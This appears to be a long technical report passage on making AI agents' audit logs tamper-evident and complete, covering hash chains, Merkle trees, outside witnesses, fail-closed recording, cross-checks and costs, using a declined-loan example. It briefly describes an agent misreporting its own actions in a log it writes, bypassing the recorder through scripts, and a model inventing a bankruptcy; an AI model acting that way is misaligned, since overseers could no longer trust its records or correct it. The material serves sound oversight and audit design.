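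Like a chain, a tree doesn't stop the lender from keeping two logs, one with the bankruptcy and one without, and showing the first to the applicant and the second to the regulator. Cryptographers call this equivocation, or a fork. Each log would pass every check on its own, so the applicant and the regulator can detect the fork only by comparing roots.

### Anchoring with an outside witness

Anchoring means depositing the log's latest fingerprint with a party outside the lender's control. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source logging tool for agents. The tool's witness stores only the number of records and the latest fingerprint. In the three-record example, the witness would hold 3 and h₃. If the lender then edited the summary and recomputed the chain, the last fingerprint would no longer match h₃. If it removed the refusal, the log would contain 2 records instead of 3.

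A witness run by the lender proves nothing to the applicant. This is true even though Brian Kuan, the developer of Halo-record, who plans to fund the project by selling an independent witness service, has a financial interest in stressing it.

Several kinds of outsider can serve as a witness. A timestamping authority signs a fingerprint and its arrival time, which takes about 50 to 200 milliseconds by Sharif's estimate. A transparency log adds the fingerprint to its own public tree. A public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together, can store it in a transaction. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) proposes a group of witnesses who together sign each statement, publish what they have signed, and run any quick automatic checks on it, such as whether it follows the agreed rules.

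In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), the witness is the customer's own software. The agent's side signs a checkpoint after each record and sends it to the customer's program, which keeps it only if the count has gone up by exactly one and the new fingerprint extends the last one. The agent's side also signs a checkpoint before each tool call, and the call runs only after the customer's program has verified and stored that checkpoint. Including such a checkpoint when filing a case on a blockchain raises the fees by about 18%. A loan applicant's phone could also act as the witness, since the applicant has a stronger reason to keep the fingerprint than any third party.

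Anchoring protects only records made before the latest deposit. A lender that anchors at midnight can rewrite the 10:02 refusal until that night's deposit. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that an operator may also delay a deposit on purpose, so someone has to watch for late ones. The witness holds only a fingerprint of the record, so if the lender loses the record or refuses to hand it over, the witness can confirm that it existed but not what was in it.

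### Whom the checker has to trust

The table compares the methods from the point of view of an applicant's lawyer who receives a log from the lender.

| Method | Whom or what the lawyer has to trust | Could the lender rewrite its log unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | The lender and its storage supplier | Yes, if it can get round the device |
| Hash chain that the lender keeps | The lender | Yes |
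| Signed hash chain | Whoever holds the signing key | Yes, if the lender holds the key and nobody has an earlier copy |
| Timestamping authority | The authority | Only the part since the last timestamp |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, or others who compare its roots | Only the part since the last deposit |
| Blockchain anchoring | The blockchain's continued operation | Only the part since the last deposit |

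Bindschaedler and colleagues built a system around blockchain anchoring, but they recommend it only for disputes between parties who have not agreed on a neutral intermediary. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and they think a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor. This advice seems right, and it probably rules out a blockchain for most lenders, because a regulator or an industry body could name an acceptable timestamping service in advance.

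Anchoring a log on a blockchain also takes far fewer resources than keeping the log itself there. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* discusses two systems from 2019 that relied on groups of computers to agree on the log's contents. These systems provide strong guarantees, but they need several machines and add a delay while the machines reach agreement.

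### An unchanged record can be false

A successful check proves that a record has not changed since the lender anchored it, but not that the record was true. The summary with the invented bankruptcy correctly passes every test in this section, because the model did write it. A stated reason that omits the real cause of the refusal would also pass, as would a credit file that a faulty harness garbled before logging it. The checks also do not cover decisions that never reached the log.

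An agent that can write to its own log can misreport what it did, and every later check will then confirm that the false report is unchanged.

Sharif's draft allows an agent to record its own actions at the lowest two of its five trust levels. At the others it recommends a separate recorder, such as a gateway, on the grounds that a separate recorder has no incentive to omit or alter anything. That holds for the agent's mistakes but not for the lender's, because the lender will often run the gateway too. The draft's implementation notes suggest a safer arrangement, in which the operator controls a searchable copy of the log, a compliance team or an outside auditor holds an append-only copy, and the two copies are compared every hour or every day. Only the outside auditor would be independent of the lender.

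### Tests of the Agent Flight Recorder

The Agent Flight Recorder combines most of these techniques in about 1,500 lines of code. It records each action in a chain, groups the records into batches, builds a Merkle tree for each batch, and stores one 32-byte fingerprint per batch on a public blockchain. Each fingerprint includes the previous one, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap.

Bindschaedler and colleagues added the layers one at a time and attacked a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions, including the last two. The table shows how often the checks detected each attack.

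| Attack | Chain only | With Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two records | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

No check raised a false alarm. The chain missed edits to the last record and its deletion because, in this design, each record's fingerprint is stored only in the next record, and the last record has none after it. The Merkle tree caught these changes because it already contained the last record's fingerprint, but this works only if the attacker leaves the stored tree unchanged. An owner who rebuilt both the chain and the tree would escape detection until the fingerprints were outside the owner's control, so the last column is the one that matters in a dispute with the lender.

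These percentages come from a few deterministic attacks of known types. They confirm that the program implements the mathematics correctly, but they don't estimate how well it would withstand a determined attacker, who would be more likely to target the keys or bypass the recorder.

Speed is hardly an obstacle. The complete system took a median of 48 microseconds per record and used 512 bytes. The paper's measurements show that these figures are totals, although its abstract presents them as added overhead. Plain logging without protection took 20 microseconds and used 272 bytes, so the protection and the richer record format together added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. About one record in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because the program had to prepare a blockchain transaction at the end of each batch, which in practice it could do in the background. A replay of five real runs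 by a programming agent showed the same pattern, though the runs contained only 38 events.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also deposited 100 fingerprints on a test blockchain and estimated prices from the measured workload. Anchoring 100,000 records in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At six records per application, as in the trace of the declined loan, $2.30 would cover more than 16,000 applications. Batches of ten would raise the price on the cheaper network to about $23 but, at one event per second, would shorten the unprotected period from 100 seconds to ten.

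The record format made investigations easier. In one planted incident, a text search of the plain log for safety-rule checks returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant. A search of the structured fields returned only that match. The researchers wrote both the incident and the queries, so a real investigation would probably show a smaller difference.

The recorder deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that reasoning text varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and that providers' contracts may forbid customers to log it. A lender using the recorder would meet Tier 3's cryptographic requirement but would have to add the written reasons that Tiers 2 and 3 both require.

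*Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) proposes bundling each message between organisations with its Merkle proof, the signed checkpoints, the witness's signature and the public keys. An auditor can then verify the message offline years later, even if the companies' servers no longer exist. Since the keys come in the same bundle, the auditor still needs another way to confirm whose they are.

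### The internet drafts

No internet standard yet specifies how to protect an agent's log, but several people have submitted proposals to the IETF as internet drafts. Anyone can submit a draft, and it lapses after six months unless the author renews it.

*Agent Audit Trail*, by Raza Sharif of the company CyberSecAI, is the most detailed of them. Sharif published the first version in March 2026 and the current version on 19 August. The current version expires on 19 February 2027. It is an individual draft that Sharif hopes to make a standard, but the IETF's public listing for the March version showed no working group behind it and no recorded consensus. A lender that adopts the format should expect it to change.

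Programmers who had built working software from the March version pointed out that a log could follow its format even if the system wrote every entry after the action, so an entry marked "denied" would not show that anything had been stopped. The August version therefore requires each record to state whether the system wrote it before, during or after the action. For systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, any action that changes outside data needs one record of the authorisation beforehand and, as a rule, another of the result afterwards. The refusal in the loan system would be such an action. The August version also adds optional outside timestamps and a field that identifies which component wrote the record.

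To protect privacy, the format forbids raw inputs and outputs in the audit records and stores only their fingerprints. The lender therefore has to keep the full text in a separate system, which the draft permits, and link it to the log, as with OpenTelemetry's default settings. An investigator can then use the fingerprints to confirm that the stored text is the original.

Competing drafts put more emphasis on who runs the log. In the IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), also an individual draft, the platform that operates the log signs each statement. The agent never has the key, so it can't forge its own trail. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) goes further by assigning the transparency log to an independent "evidence custodian", while the agent's operator only submits signed records. Of these proposals, it comes closest to what the applicant needs, but the April version expired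 on 15 October 2026. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) focuses on how agents pass tasks to one another. Kühlewind and Birkholz, who work at Ericsson and the Fraunhofer research organisation, updated the draft in September.

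## How can an organisation know that no decision is missing?

Suppose the lender's agent refuses 40 applications in a day, but its log contains only 39 refusals. If the system never wrote the fortieth record, every fingerprint in the log still matches, including the one held by an outside witness. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not a goal of their recorder. It protects the events it receives but cannot guarantee that it receives all of them.

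Financial auditors check separately whether recorded events happened and whether every event has a record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies this distinction to an invented firm whose agent e-mails documents. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes every check. It lists three e-mails with attachments to outside addresses, but the mail server delivered four from the agent's account. Zhao also cites a 2026 preprint in which a hash chain detected none of the 28 omissions and fabrications planted in a harness's log of itself, while a log kept outside the harness detected all 28.

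### Three gaps between the log and the agent's actions

| Gap | In the loan example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The action bypasses the recorder | A script run by the agent changes the application directly, without going through the gateway | Compare the log with the loan system's own records |
| A failure destroys the record | The gateway allows the refusal, then crashes before it has saved the record | Save the record before allowing the call |
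| The action never happens | The gateway records that it allowed the refusal, but the harness has already stopped waiting and never sends it | Record the result as well as the permission |

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) measured the bypass gap by comparing the records of several control products with the operating system's record of events. A gateway recorded the tool calls that passed through it, but not the files that the agent's software wrote or the programs it started by other routes. Combining a gateway with the harness's own controls gave more detail about the same actions but covered no others. Most products in the survey sit at points that cover relatively few of the routes an agent can take.

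### When the records database stops

Suppose the database that holds the agent's records stops working at 10:02:25, one second before the agent enters the refusal. A fail-closed system blocks the tool call because it cannot record the call, while a fail-open system lets it run.

A gateway can answer the harness first and save the record in the background, which is faster, but a crash between the two steps destroys the only evidence. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, argues that no queue or cryptographic proof removes this risk. For the evidence to survive a crash, the system has to write the record and wait until it is on disk before answering.

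A fail-open system can limit the damage by writing a gap marker, a short note that a call ran without its normal record. It has to save the note somewhere other than the failed database, such as the local disk of the machine running the harness.

| How the system records | Does the agent enter the refusal? | What an auditor finds later |
|---|---|---|
| In the background | Yes | The record, if it was still in memory when the database came back; otherwise nothing |
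| Fail-open, no marker | Yes | Nothing |
| Fail-open with a gap marker | Yes | A note that the call ran without a normal record |
| Fail-closed | No | An application that is still open |

Failing closed would do this applicant little harm, since the agent could decide her application when the database came back. It would be a worse choice for an agent that blocks stolen bank cards, because thieves could keep spending during the outage.

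### Shaw's fault tests

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested the record-first design on Oathpost, a system that checks an agent's tool calls against an organisation's rules. In this study, a "decision" is Oathpost's ruling on whether a call may run. For the loan agent, the decision would be Oathpost's ruling that the agent may enter a refusal, not the agent's judgement that the applicant is a poor risk.

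The software around the agent sends each proposed call to Oathpost and waits. Oathpost checks the rules, the delegated permissions and any emergency stop, then adds its ruling to a hash chain in a PostgreSQL database. It answers only after the database confirms that the record is on disk. If any of this fails, it normally returns an error instead of a ruling. The software around the agent then either blocks the call or runs it and saves a gap marker, depending on its own setting. By default it runs the call, so an organisation that wants fail-closed behaviour has to switch it on.

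Shaw defined a complete record by five properties:

- If the agent's software received a ruling, the chain contains exactly one record of it, with the same outcome.
- No request has more than one record.
- Every record belongs to a request that the software actually sent.
- The chain passes its integrity checks.
- Under the fail-closed setting, a call runs only after a recorded permission. Under the fail-open setting, every call that runs leaves a record or a gap marker.

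To test the first four, Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault, including crashing and freezing the database, cutting or slowing its connection, filling its storage, and crashing Oathpost itself. Shaw ran each fault five times and added five runs without any fault, for 70 in total. Each run lasted 75 seconds at 30 requests per second, and most faults lasted 20 seconds. A separate program kept its own list of requests and answers and compared it with the chain afterwards.

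| What the agent's software received | Requests |
|---|---|
| A ruling | 125,112 |
| An error | 29,166 |
| No answer | 1,668 |
| Total | 155,946 |

Every ruling the software received was in the chain exactly once. No request had two records, every record matched a request, and all 70 chains passed their checks.

To test whether the checking program could detect a loss, Shaw changed a database setting so that PostgreSQL confirmed each record before it was on disk, then crashed the database in five more runs. Seven rulings that the software had already received were missing afterwards, at least one from each run. All five chains still verified because the missing records were the newest ones. With this setting, the lender could send a refusal letter, lose the record of its agent's permission to refuse, and find nothing wrong with its log.

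The faults also left records of calls that may never have run. Of the requests that received no answer, 287 had a record. Another 4,548 rulings, 3.6% of the total, arrived more than two seconds after the request, which is longer than Oathpost's client library waits. A fail-closed agent would have refused the call by then, so the chain would show that the call was permitted and omit the agent's refusal. An auditor can conclude from an entry that Oathpost ruled on the call, but not that the call ran.

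Shaw tested the fifth property separately, with 17,810 calls through the client library and crashes of the database, Oathpost and Oathpost's counter store. No fail-closed call ran without a recorded permission. Among the fail-open calls, 103 ran with only a gap marker. Another 65 had both a marker and a normal record, because the client had stopped waiting while Oathpost was still working. An auditor who added the number of markers to the number of records would count those 65 calls twice.

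Shaw ran everything on one laptop that was also in ordinary use, and built both Oathpost and the program that checked it. The tests stopped the database process but never cut the power. No rulings were missing, but five runs of each fault are too few to show how rare a loss would be in years of operation.

The study also assumes that every action goes through Oathpost and that the operator is honest. The second assumption matters most to the applicant, because a dishonest lender could delete the newest records before anchoring them with an outside party. When Shaw exported the logs, the signed checkpoints sometimes lagged behind by as many as several hundred events. The results are good evidence that the design protects records against accidents, but they don't show that it protects them against a dishonest lender.

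### The price of waiting for the disk

At a low load of 20 decisions per second, saving the record took 12.9 of the 28.6 milliseconds of server time Oathpost used per decision, or about 45%. Over five repetitions, one customer organisation could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions per second, with a range of 19.4 to 63.9, while 99% of answers arrived within half a second.

The loan agent makes three tool calls per application, so 58.5 decisions per second would be enough for about 70,000 applications an hour. The delay is also small compared with the seconds the model takes to respond.

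Each record contains the fingerprint of the one before it, so Oathpost has to add records to a chain one at a time, which limits the rate. Organisations with separate chains don't wait for one another. When Shaw pushed the system to its limit, four organisations together completed about 3.1 times as many decisions as one.

Beshane found a much larger slowdown in a smaller prototype. It handled about 27,193 requests per second when it kept records in memory, but only about 242 when it forced each record to disk. The median wait rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. Adding workers did not raise the lower rate, because they all had to queue for the same log.

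In Shaw's system, by contrast, giving up the disk guarantee raised the sustained rate only from 58.5 to 59.6 decisions per second, well within the variation between runs. The two results are compatible because forcing a record to disk took roughly 4 milliseconds in Beshane's test and 2.5 in Shaw's, but Beshane's prototype did little else, while Shaw's spent another 10 milliseconds or so per record exchanging data with the database and preparing the record. A lender with a similar database would therefore gain almost nothing by weakening the guarantee. It would gain more by keeping the database close to the gateway, since Shaw estimates that 3 extra milliseconds per exchange would roughly halve the maximum rate.

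Beshane's prototype offers both modes, and each answer comes with a signed receipt that shows whether the record had reached the disk. An organisation that chose the faster mode for minor actions could at least tell an auditor which records a crash might have destroyed.

### Records lost without a crash

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) studied a system with separate components for proposing, approving, carrying out and auditing an agent's actions. In the main test, which ran one action at a time, every action had a complete set of records.

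When two processes wrote to the log at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared, and with eight, 31.32% did. Nothing crashed, and the system gave no warning. The software that read the log also skipped damaged lines without reporting them, so an auditor using it would not have noticed the damage.

Jing fixed the losses by letting only one process write at a time and forcing each record to disk. No records disappeared in five repetitions with one, two, four and eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Without these changes, a lender that tested its loan agent on one application at a time could find no records missing, then start losing them when the agent handled several applications at once.

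### The case for fail-open observation

With fail-closed recording, the agent stops whenever the records database stops. Under most of the faults Shaw tested, a fifth to a quarter of all requests received an error. These were nearly all the requests the software sent during the fault.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a different choice at PayPal, whose gateway for language models serves more than 12,000 developers and handles over 2,000 voice calls at once. The gateway's access rules and data protection fail closed, because a rule that stops applying during an outage gives no protection. Its monitoring fails open, on the principle that "a telemetry outage must never become a traffic outage", so a customer's call continues even if a logging server is down.

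This is a good argument when the records are used for monitoring, which mainly needs to show trends and faults. It is weaker when they are used as evidence, because no other record can replace a missing record of one applicant's refusal, and because an agent is more likely to do something that needs explaining during a fault.

PayPal's gateway, whose recording fails open, at first held its usage records in a queue in memory. It silently lost records when the queue was full, when repeated attempts to send them failed, when a server shut down, and when a user disconnected early. The gateway now writes a line to a log on the machine itself for every request, including rejected and interrupted ones. A crash can still destroy a few seconds of entries, but a full queue no longer can, so recording can fail open and still limit how many records it loses.

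Other systems also accept losses:

- *NovaFabric*, an open-source recorder for agent runs, never blocks the agent by default. According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, it logs its own errors and lets the run continue. Shaw adds that it drops events when it can't reach the server that collects them.
- Open Policy Agent, a program for evaluating rules that Oathpost itself uses, keeps its decision logs in memory and uploads them periodically. When the memory set aside for them is full, it discards the oldest entries, according to Shaw.

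A lender can use different settings for different tools. Shaw describes Tracekit, a research system that has a setting for each class of tool and later writes a signed gap record for any call that ran during an outage. The loan agent could look up the lending policy under the fail-open setting, since reading it again does no harm, but it would have to wait for a working database before entering a refusal.

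### When the harness crashes halfway

Even if the harness saves a record before every call, it may crash after sending the refusal but before recording the result, leaving an unfinished entry in the log. If the harness repeats the call, the applicant may get two letters. If it marks the call as successful, her application may remain undecided.

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested ten kinds of fault in more than 7,500 trials on each of two computers. The full version of the software gave each action a fixed identifier, so that the target system could reject a repeat, and checked the target system after a crash. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, it never carried out an action twice, while each of three simpler versions did so 117 times.

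Xu then switched off only the step that checks the target system. The software still did not repeat any actions, but in all 100 crashes that followed an action, it couldn't determine whether the action had taken effect. With the check on, it could determine this every time. For the loan agent, the check means looking up application 4417 in the loan system after a crash, before doing anything else.

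The full version ran at about one-seventh the speed of the fail-open version. When Xu made evidence writes fail, the full version left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. It saved this evidence after acting, so in the loan example the refusal would already have gone through, and the harness would only have kept it from being marked as finished. A system can block an action for lack of a record only if it writes the record before acting.

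### Comparing the log with other records

Zhao recommends checking an agent's log in both directions against a record that neither the agent nor the team running it writes. For the declined loan, an auditor would check that every refusal in the loan system has a log entry, and that every refusal in the log appears in the loan system.

| Loan system | Agent's log | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
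| Refusal | Matching entry | The record is in order |
| Refusal | No entry | The agent bypassed the recorder, a failure destroyed the record, or an employee used the agent's account |
| No refusal | Entry allowing one | The ruling arrived too late, or the harness crashed before sending the call |

The auditor should match individual cases rather than totals, because the totals would still agree if the log omitted three refusals and included three that never happened. Matching is easiest if both systems store the same identifier for each call.

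The agent also needs its own account in the loan system. In Zhao's example, the agent's account was shared, so without further records an auditor could not establish that the agent, rather than a person, had sent the fourth e-mail.

The credit bureau's list of requests can serve as another check, and so can the refusal letters, which the lender cannot delete once applicants have them. A letter with no matching log entry would show that the log is incomplete, even if the lender's own systems showed no gap.

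It is much harder to prove that nothing is missing. Zhao shows that if the operator can leave out actions, the operator's records alone cannot establish that every action complied with a policy. The auditor needs an independent record in which any violation would have to appear, such as the log of a gateway that every action must pass through. In an internet draft cited by Shaw, K. Zhang goes further, stating that inspecting records can never settle whether some actions went unrecorded.

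According to Shaw, the latest revision of Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* adds signed statements of completeness. These give an auditor a definite claim to test, but the claim still comes from the operator.

If a lender has lost an hour of its authorisation log, an auditor who finds no record of a permission from that hour can't conclude that nobody gave one. Zhao would call that case undecidable and report the lost log as a separate failing.

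The lender can also look for gaps before a complaint arrives. It can send test applications with known identifiers through a copy of its system, stop the records database partway, and then check whether each one was recorded. It should repeat the test with a setting known to lose records, as Shaw did, to confirm that the test can detect a loss. It should also process many applications at once, since Jing's log lost records only after a second process began writing to it.

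## What does each tier cost?

FINOS warns that Tiers 2 and 3 significantly increase spending on tokens and storage, but it gives no figures. A rough estimate for the lender must include storage, engineering, the tokens for written reasons, and the people who read the records.

The costs in this section are for an agent that makes a million loan decisions a year, with 20 tool calls each. The declined loan took only three calls, but an agent that also verified income, identity and existing debts could easily make 20. All prices are 2026 list prices in US dollars, before any volume discount.

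### Tokens for written reasons

Assume also that each reason takes 150 tokens. The reason and alternatives in the sample Tier 2 entry take about 60 tokens, by the rule of thumb in Anthropic's *Pricing* that a token is about three-quarters of an English word. The reasoning of the tool-using spoken agent in *VoxMind* (2026) averaged about 84 tokens and did not get longer as the agent gained more tools. So 150 is fairly generous, and it comes to 3,000 tokens per decision and 3 billion per year.

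OpenAI charges $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, its mid-priced model, so writing the reasons would cost $30,000 a year. But each reason stays in the context, so the model reads it again on every later call. It reads the first reason 19 more times, the second 18 more times, and so on, for a total of 28,500 tokens per decision. At the normal input price of $2 per million, rereading would cost $57,000 a year, nearly twice as much as the writing.

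Prompt caching removes most of that cost. The provider stores a processed form of the earlier text, charging $2.50 per million tokens to store it and $0.10 per million each time the model rereads it. Rereading then costs about $9,700.

| Model | Writing the reasons | Re-reading them, with caching | Total | Total without caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $1,500 | $600 | $2,100 | $4,350 |
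| GPT-6.2 Sol | $30,000 | $9,700 | $39,700 | $87,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $120,000 | $38,800 | $158,800 | $348,000 |

Tier 2 costs about four cents in tokens per loan decision with Sol and caching. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the context, the lender already pays about $138,000 a year for input alone, so the reasons add less than 29% to its token bill.

A lender could also ask for a reason only before the final decision, which would cost $1,500 with Sol. That falls short of Tier 2, but it covers the decision that applicants ask about.

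Written reasons may also change how many tool calls the agent makes. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that reasoning before each decision also suppressed tool calls that hard tasks needed. If its bill rises less than expected after the move to Tier 2, the lender should check whether the agent has stopped looking something up.

### Falling prices and longer runs

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past five years, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of work by the research group Epoch AI. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, and the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year after two years. At those rates, the lender's $39,700 would fall to between $3,100 and $8,400 within a year.

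The lender gets this saving only if it keeps moving to cheaper models. Much of the measured decline in prices comes from small new models reaching scores that once required large ones. The price of Sol did not change between versions 6.1 and 6.2, and Astra's output price fell only from $50 to $40 per million tokens between versions 6 and 6.2. At OpenAI's prices, Luna would write and re-read the reasons for about a nineteenth of what Sol costs, but the lender would first have to test whether Luna decides loans as well as Sol does.

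Roodman and Bye also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

Longer runs would raise the cost of the reasons. If the agent made 200 calls per decision instead of 20, it would write ten times as many reasons and re-read each far more often. Their cost with Sol would rise about 17-fold, to $670,000, more than cancelling a 13-fold fall in price. But the rest of the bill would grow even faster, so the reasons would add only about 13% to the cost of input.

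Runs are also hard to budget for. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that programming agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a typical single-round reasoning task, and that the most expensive runs of a task generally cost twice as much as the cheapest. *TokenCast* (2026) reports up to 30-fold differences between runs of the same task.

Four cents is not a good reason to avoid Tier 2 for a loan worth thousands of dollars, but it could be for an agent that sorts millions of e-mails with an expensive model.

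### Delay

The time a model takes to write a reason is roughly proportional to the reason's length in tokens. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, a 150-token reason takes 1.5 seconds, so 20 reasons add 30 seconds to each decision. A customer on the phone would notice that delay, but an applicant waiting for a letter would not. Some providers sell extra speed. For example, Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 5.5 doubles the price of every token.

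Recording the steps takes almost no time by comparison. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) measured a median delay of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for most kinds of step, or less than half a millisecond over 20 calls. Waiting for a record to reach the disk took about 13 milliseconds in Shaw's tests, which would add about a quarter of a second over 20 calls.

### Storage

A harness that saves the full context before every call stores the same text many times. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, it saves 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 40,000 at the twentieth, for a total of 420,000. If it saved only what was new, it would store 40,000. For n steps that each add s tokens, the totals are:

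- Full context every time: s × n(n + 1)/2
- New text only: s × n

The first total is (n + 1)/2 times the second, or 10.5 times for 20 steps and about 100 times for 200. *Beyond Context Limits* (2025) points out that the cost of running an agent can grow in the same way when each step is a new request that repeats everything before it.

At about four bytes per token, a million decisions produce 1.68 terabytes a year with naive logging and 160 gigabytes without the repetition. The written reasons add 12 gigabytes to the smaller figure, and the structured fields add another 10 if each record matches the 524-byte average in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, for a total of 182 gigabytes.

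The table shows what it would cost to keep one year's records in different places.

| Where the lender keeps 182 GB | For how long | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Archive storage | One year | $2.40 |
| Standard storage | One year | $41 |
| Searchable logs | 30 days | $68 |
| A tracing product for AI agents | The product's standard period | About $32,000 |

The first two rows use Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing*. The third uses a March 2026 price list from Datadog, which sells monitoring software. Datadog charges $0.10 per gigabyte it takes in and $2.50 per million entries it keeps searchable for 30 days. The last row is for Datadog's agent tracing product, which starts at $160 a month for 100,000 recorded model calls. The lender makes about 1.67 million calls a month, and the estimate assumes that calls beyond the first 100,000 cost the same per call.

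The higher tiers produce a lot of data, as FINOS says, but plain storage costs very little. Even naive logging would cost only about $375 a year. The lender would spend $39,700 to generate its written reasons and less than $3 a year to store them. Storage becomes expensive when the lender pays for a specialised product to display every trace.

Very small files are the exception. Amazon bills every file in some of its cheaper storage classes as at least 128 kilobytes, according to AWS's *Amazon S3*, so a 524-byte record costs as much as one about 250 times its size. Google Cloud charges $0.05 per thousand files written to its archive. If the lender archived 20 million records separately there, it would pay $1,000 to write them and a few dollars to keep them. It should bundle the records into large files first, and keep the originals until it has confirmed that each bundle is complete.

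### What cheaper records give up as evidence

Deduplication means storing repeated text only once. The simplest form is to save only the new messages, but this can fail when the harness trims or compacts earlier ones. A safer method is to give each piece of text a fingerprint, store the piece once, and save an ordered list of fingerprints for every call. An investigator can then rebuild exactly what the model received, and the lists take up less than seven kilobytes per decision if each step adds one piece. But many records then depend on the same piece. If the lender lost its only copy of the lending policy, a million records would become incomplete, so it should keep a second copy elsewhere.

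Sampling does far more damage to the evidence. If the lender keeps 1% of its traces, it will be unable to answer 99 complaints in 100. It may also miss rare errors. If the model invents a bankruptcy in one decision in 10,000, or 100 times a year, a random 1% sample has a 37% chance of containing none of those cases. Keeping every refusal and sampling only the approvals would help with complaints but leave fewer approved applicants to compare with the refused ones in a test for discrimination.

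Storing the full set costs $41 a year, so sampling it saves almost nothing. Sampling makes more sense for the tracing product. The $160 plan would cover about 6% of the lender's model calls, which is probably enough for engineers to monitor speed and common faults. The full set stays in plain storage for audits.

The lender could also record less detail. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a record of the whole run supports only a coarse audit, while a record of each step supports debugging. Tracing individual claims to their sources takes more work, and tracing individual tokens takes the most. The invented bankruptcy is a false claim, so to find it the lender would need at least the text of the summary and the credit file.

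Cold storage is cheaper but takes longer to read, which slows investigators down. Moving older records there loses no evidence as long as the records and their fingerprints stay intact. AWS lists typical retrieval times of one to five minutes for urgent queries on small archives, three to five hours for standard queries and five to twelve hours for bulk ones. Google charges $0.05 per gibibyte to read archived data, or about $8.50 for the lender's whole year, and bills for at least 365 days of storage even if the lender deletes the data sooner. The move would save this lender less than $40 a year, which is hardly worth the trouble, though it might be worthwhile for an organisation with thousands of times as much data.

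### Engineers and readers

FINOS gives no figures for staff, so this part of the estimate uses assumptions that each lender should replace with its own. Suppose an engineer costs $200,000 a year and a reviewer costs $50 an hour. Suppose also that the records take a quarter of an engineer's time at Tier 1, half at Tier 2, and two full-time engineers at Tier 3, where live monitoring accounts for most of the increase.

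A complete trace with reasons contains about 32,000 words, which take more than two hours to read at 240 words per minute. Reading only the 20 reasons takes about nine minutes. Reviewing a random 1% sample at ten minutes per case takes 1,667 hours a year and costs $83,000.

If written reasons shortened each review by five minutes, they would save about $42,000, slightly more than they cost in tokens. But a reviewer who read only the reasons would miss anything left out of them, including the bankruptcy in the sample entry.

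At Tier 0, a person has to check every decision. Two minutes each would take 33,333 hours and cost $1.67 million.

| Annual cost | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons, with GPT-6.2 Sol | $0 | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Storage and anchoring | Almost nothing | $38 | $41 | $500 |
| Engineering (assumed) | Little | $50,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| People who check decisions (assumed) | $1,667,000 | $83,000 | $83,000 | $83,000 |
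| Total | $1,667,000 | $133,000 | $223,000 | $523,000 |

On these assumptions, Tier 0, which keeps the fewest records, is by far the most expensive tier for a high-volume lender. It is the least expensive for a programming agent if colleagues would review the agent's code anyway, because it then adds almost no work.

The Tier 3 figure includes $460 for anchoring, at the price Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated for a cheap blockchain. The same anchoring would cost nearly $1.4 million on the main Ethereum network. The Tier 3 figure does not include staff to respond to live alerts.

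A language model can read far more records than people can. Anthropic charges $1 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5 when the customer can wait for the results, so the model could read all one million traces for about $43,000. For example, it could compare every summary with the credit file. It would miss some errors, so people should still check a random sample.

### The cost of too little evidence

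FINOS lists thorough investigation of incidents and the ability to explain decisions among the benefits of good records, again without figures. Suppose the lender refused 400,000 of its million applications, then learned that its model had invented bankruptcies in some of them. With Tier 1 records, a language model could check every refusal for about $16,000, and staff would reopen only the cases it flagged. At Tier 0, the lender could not tell which applicants the error had affected. Reopening all 400,000 cases at ten minutes each would cost $3.3 million at the same assumed wage, about 25 times the annual cost of Tier 1.

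Old records matter too, because incidents can take months to find or document. Anthropic found its January incident after about seven months, and OpenAI took almost two months to document the Medicare breach. A year of storage costs $41, so cost is not a good reason to delete such records after 30 days. The other arguments for deleting them are about privacy, court orders and the cost of a leak.

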